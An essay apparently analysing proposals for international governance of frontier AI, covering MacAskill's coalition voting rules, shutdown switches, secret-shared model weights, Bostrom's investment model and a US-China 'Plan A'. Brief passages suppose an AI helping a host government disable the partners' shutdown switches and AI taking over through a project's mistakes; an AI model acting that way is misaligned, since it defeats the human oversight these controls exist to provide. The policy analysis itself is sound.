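Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ calculations, about fifty times what GPT-4's training required. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage.

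A country could also stay out of the project and agree not to train frontier models. It would get cheap access to some of the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of a 10% stake reserved for all such countries. The project would divide half of that stake equally among countries and half by population. China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get a little under 1% of the project. A non-member that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

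The four decisions that make up control of an AI system would go to different people.

| Decision | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| What to train | The United States, within a safety policy that needs two thirds of the votes |
| What it should value | Two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, who set limits such as no loyalty to one country or person |
| Who may use it | Two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, for each release |
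| When to switch it off | The leaders of all nine founders, who would have access to shutdown switches |

The United States would run everything else. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that letting it "call the shots day to day" makes the plan more realistic and less bureaucratic, and that sharing a few decisions provides most of the benefits of an international project.

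### Why Washington shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global satellite system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US committed to a joint system before consulting any other country. It wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

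In 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If a vote on matters such as budgets or launches was deadlocked for 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

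Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A permanent agreement capped the American share of votes at 40% from 1973. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The United States gave up its majority after nine years, which is encouraging, but it had little to fear from losing a vote about satellites because its armed forces had their own. MacAskill's treaty would also begin with interim terms, which members would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the project might have built superintelligence. In that case, Washington would have far more to lose from a renegotiation than it did in 1973, and its partners might have nothing left to bargain with.

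### The voting arithmetic

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else has only 48% of the votes. Any four of the other eight founders could also block one, since that would leave at most five in favour.

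To reach two thirds of the votes, the United States would need another 14.7%. The other eight founders have 15% between them. If they share it equally, each has just under 2%, and the United States would need all eight unless other countries voted with it. Together, the nine founders would have 67%, just enough to reach two thirds without any other country. One online critic called the plan a world dictatorship by the Five Eyes. The critic wrongly gave the Five Eyes the whole 67%, but people in countries outside the group, such as Brazil, might object to rule by nine countries nearly as much as to rule by five.

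These figures assume that countries own all the shares. Outsiders could buy 23% of the project, and some of them would be companies, which get no vote. The table shows how the votes would change if only shares owned by countries counted.

| Who buys the outside 23% | United States | Other founders | Other countries | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only countries | 52% | 15% | 33% | 14.7% |
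| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 16.9% | 24.3% | 7.9% |
| Only companies | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13% | None |

If companies bought all the shares on offer, only the founders' test would restrain the United States. The same could be true on the first day, because the project would sell these shares in stages and no outsider would own any yet. The table assumes that the countries sharing the reserved 10% can vote, which MacAskill leaves unclear. If they can't, the American share in the last row rises to 77.6%.

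The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note leaves out the founders' test. It requires only two thirds of the votes, even to amend the treaty or decide which countries deserve its benefits. It also opens investment to companies worth more than $1 trillion, most of which are American. The omission is probably a mistake in a rough draft, but a president who signed that text might be able to run the whole project without persuading anyone.

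### Is the coalition safer than the United States alone?

MacAskill's main argument for the coalition is that no single country would control superintelligence. Each partner would fear the others and insist on checks. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so most leaders in a coalition of democracies probably would not.

Suppose each founding country's leader has a 10% chance of being willing to make the AI serve a dictator. In a US-only project, the risk is 10%, because only the president has to be willing. In the coalition, the president would also need at least five of the eight partners to be willing. If the leaders' characters are independent, the combined chance is about 1 in 23,000. The real risk would be much higher, because the United States can put pressure on all its allies at once, and a president could skip the vote and have the AI retrained in secret. The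 coalition's protection therefore depends heavily on whether foreign officials can see what happens inside the data centres.

The effect on the risk of losing control of AI is less clear. MacAskill hopes that pooling resources would lengthen the lead over rivals and leave more time for caution. But every recent frontier model is American, so the allies would mostly add money, researchers and chips, and Washington already has access to many of these. MacAskill also worries that a bureaucratic project might fall behind or make mistakes that let AI take over. The shutdown switches are an improvement, because an ally such as Japan could stop a system it considered dangerous even if the White House wanted to continue.

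More partners would mean more people who could steal the model. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the physicist Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. But several other spies were American, so excluding foreigners would not have kept the bomb secret.

Belfield also thinks China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since a president could not easily persuade several governments to join one in secret. This is a good argument if the partners have to agree before anyone uses the AI as a weapon. Otherwise, China would face an American-led monopoly that also controlled most of the chip supply chain. That might frighten it more than the United States alone, and a small share of the profits would do little to reassure it.

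MacAskill only tentatively prefers an international project. He has become more hesitant since he wrote the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

### What could bring Washington in

MacAskill lists several benefits that might persuade Washington to accept a coalition. Partners would share the cost and supply researchers. Some of the best American researchers might refuse to work for a president they distrusted but agree to join an international project and accept its strict security. The United States would get priority access to advanced chips, and Americans would gain some protection against their own leaders.

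The other founders' money is unlikely to be decisive. Their 15% stake would require them to contribute $150 billion to a project costing $1 trillion. The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Reliable access to chips is a better offer, because no amount of American money could quickly replace the Dutch machines and Asian factories that make them.

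If inducements failed, the other countries could turn to threats. They could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or sell them to China. They could forbid their citizens to work on American AI, or close their markets to it. They could build a rival system, or even threaten cyberattacks or war.

Withholding chips is the most believable of these threats, but it would work slowly. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were already in the United States in May 2025, and an embargo would not switch them off. In Sytsma's simulations, such restrictions usually failed if there was an intelligence explosion. Allies would therefore have to make the threat early, when they would be least sure it was necessary.

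They might also be too dependent on the United States to carry it out. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection, and Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain and France would defend them. Selling the equipment to China instead would help the country they most want protection from.

MacAskill calls the rival system an "Airbus for AGI", after the European company that ended American dominance of large airliners. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China could probably build frontier models within a few years by pooling their computers. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, such countries. But that includes people who work elsewhere, such as a French researcher at OpenAI, who might not want to move home. These countries also have far less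 money committed. Belfield mentions a reported European Commission proposal to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which each year would be about 3% of what the American companies are spending now.

European governments once considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but they realized their technology was too far behind and negotiated for the best terms they could get. They still got some power over important decisions because Washington wanted their cooperation for its own reasons. MacAskill similarly thinks the threats need not be very credible, since his plan asks so little of the United States. Most of the votes do ask little, but the shutdown switch is a large concession.

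### Foreign hands on the switch

Washington has given an ally a veto over powerful weapons before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 Thor nuclear missiles, and launching one required both a British and an American officer to turn a key. But the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that Britain could not stop it from using.

The Quebec Agreement is a closer precedent, because it gave Britain a veto over the use of every atomic bomb the United States had. Leading senators were appalled when they learned about it in 1947, and Britain gave up the veto in January 1948. Under MacAskill's plan, nobody outside the American project would have an equivalent superintelligence, so Congress would probably react the same way to a foreign-held switch.

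Senators would also have practical objections. If any one founder could shut the project down, an enemy would need to hack, bribe or frighten only one of nine governments. If each founder's switch had a 1% chance per year of being used by mistake or under pressure, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a given year would be 8.6% (1 − 0.99⁹). Requiring two or three founders to act together would make such shutdowns much rarer, but it would make the project harder to stop in a real emergency.

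MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own part of the project's chips and be able to destroy only its own. Washington would find this easier to accept because it would restrain the United States less. If the United States owned 52% of the chips, matching its share of the votes, it could keep more than half of the computing power even if its partners destroyed all of theirs.

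### Could the United States seize the project anyway?

The company running the project's data centres would probably be American, and half of them would be on American soil, where a president could send in troops within hours.

The split weights are meant to make this pointless. The project would encrypt the model and divide the key among the founders, so that a seized copy would be useless without the consent of six of them. A method called Shamir's secret sharing can do this. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one point on the line. One point could belong to any number of lines, but two points reveal the line and therefore the key. To require six founders, the project would use a curve:

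f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key and each founder knows one point on the curve. Any six founders can work out s, while five learn nothing about it.

This protects a model in storage better than one in use. A model's weights must be in usable form on the chips while it runs, so troops who captured a working data centre might not need the key. The partners would have to shut the data centre down before it was captured. But the host government could prepare for years, and the AI might help it disable the switches.

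Even if the partners destroyed every copy, American engineers would remember how they had trained the model and could start again. The safeguards would probably only delay a takeover. A delay could still deter a president who feared that China would catch up in the meantime. The partners would also have to be willing to destroy their own investment and confront the country that protects them, perhaps on ambiguous evidence.

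### Partners without votes, and investors

Belfield's own plan requires less of Washington. In his "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", the American government makes the decisions after consulting its allies, who can withdraw if they object. All the data centres are in the United States, and American security agencies guard them. Belfield ranks this arrangement above both a private and a national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and several of the advantages depend on allies having more influence than he expects them to get.

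He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and got some of the work, while the United States kept first access to the aircraft. But investing in such a programme may not protect a partner. In 2019 Washington expelled Turkey, which had helped pay for the F-35, for buying a Russian air defence system. A right to withdraw is valuable while the project still needs Dutch machines or British researchers, but once the project has built superintelligence, the United States might not mind if its partners left.

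Nick Bostrom would limit government ownership of AGI companies as far as possible. Under his "open global investment" model, private companies would develop AGI and people anywhere could buy their shares. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% of a company each. The US government could still regulate the companies and ban unsafe models, but it would promise not to nationalize them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom trusts property law more than a new treaty because property law is well established and rich people everywhere have an interest in defending it. His model is also close to the present arrangement, so it could start quickly.

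Bostrom argues that it would be fairer to the world than a US-only project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and foreigners had none, 4.2% of the world's people would own it, giving a coefficient of about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). Bostrom puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal. Control could be more concentrated than ownership. In one of his examples, some shares carry 1,000 votes each. A founder who held only 0.1% of a company's shares, all of this kind, would have just over half the votes if everyone else's shares carried one vote each.

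A more serious problem is that Washington can control a company's AI without taking anyone's shares. A promise not to nationalize Anthropic would not have prevented the Commerce Department's June letter. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. This would restore some of the leverage in MacAskill's plan, but it would also give Washington the same reasons to refuse.

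### Plan A: a deal with China first

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States starts with its main rival instead of its allies, agreeing with China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the contributors, explains how. The two governments find an estimated 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both inspect. Companies keep training models, but only up to a limit on ability that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, they pause and use it to work on alignment. Other countries join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Germany would therefore have less power than under MacAskill's plan, and China much more.

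Each country could also destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept authorising them. A president is unlikely to let China shut down American chips if he or she would not allow Britain to do so.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* supports a slowdown in principle but warns that this one could make a later race much more dangerous. Under the plan, the world's AI computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year might take about two weeks (365 ÷ 5² days). In 2040 it might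 take about 14 hours (365 ÷ 5⁴ days), so inspectors would have almost no time to notice it.

The threat of destruction might not deter cheating either. If the United States cheated, China would have to attack American data centres and expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that helps prevent nuclear attacks would then protect the cheater. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of both countries' economies.

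*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for lacking a procedure to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a promising but risky training method, and the two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited people to propose something better. MacAskill's plan, by contrast, has detailed voting rules, but they may never apply to the country most likely to compete with the United States.

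Trump has shown little interest in such a deal. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress at his summit with Xi (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). The two governments can make small agreements, such as the channel for reporting AI incidents, but Plan A would require them to trust each other's inspectors with their most valuable industry.

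### America's allies and the Manchester Compact

The June export-control letter showed allies how dependent they were. It made no exception for the Five Eyes, so a British doctor needed a licence to use Fable just as a Russian one did. An ally could respond by seeking closer ties with Washington, building its own AI or asking for international rules.

Britain has tried both closer ties with the United States and international rules, although it is hard to tell how much the June letter influenced either. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his first UN speech, in September, to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States. He also promised to seek global AI rules through the G20, despite Trump's opposition. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest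 broker. Britain may have trouble convincing China of that while it depends on American AI for its defence.

On 30 November Burnham named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will pursue the idea when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of this would give a foreign government a vote on an American model or the power to turn it off.

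Even so, Trump and his officials had repeatedly rejected international control of AI before the Compact was named. The administration might still accept parts of the Compact. Burnham's call for human oversight is close to what Bessent wants from the dialogue with China. The administration would find independent checks harder to accept if foreigners carried them out.

Washington would probably be more willing to sign if Burnham made those checks voluntary. But a voluntary agreement would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter, and British users could again lose access to the best American models the same evening.
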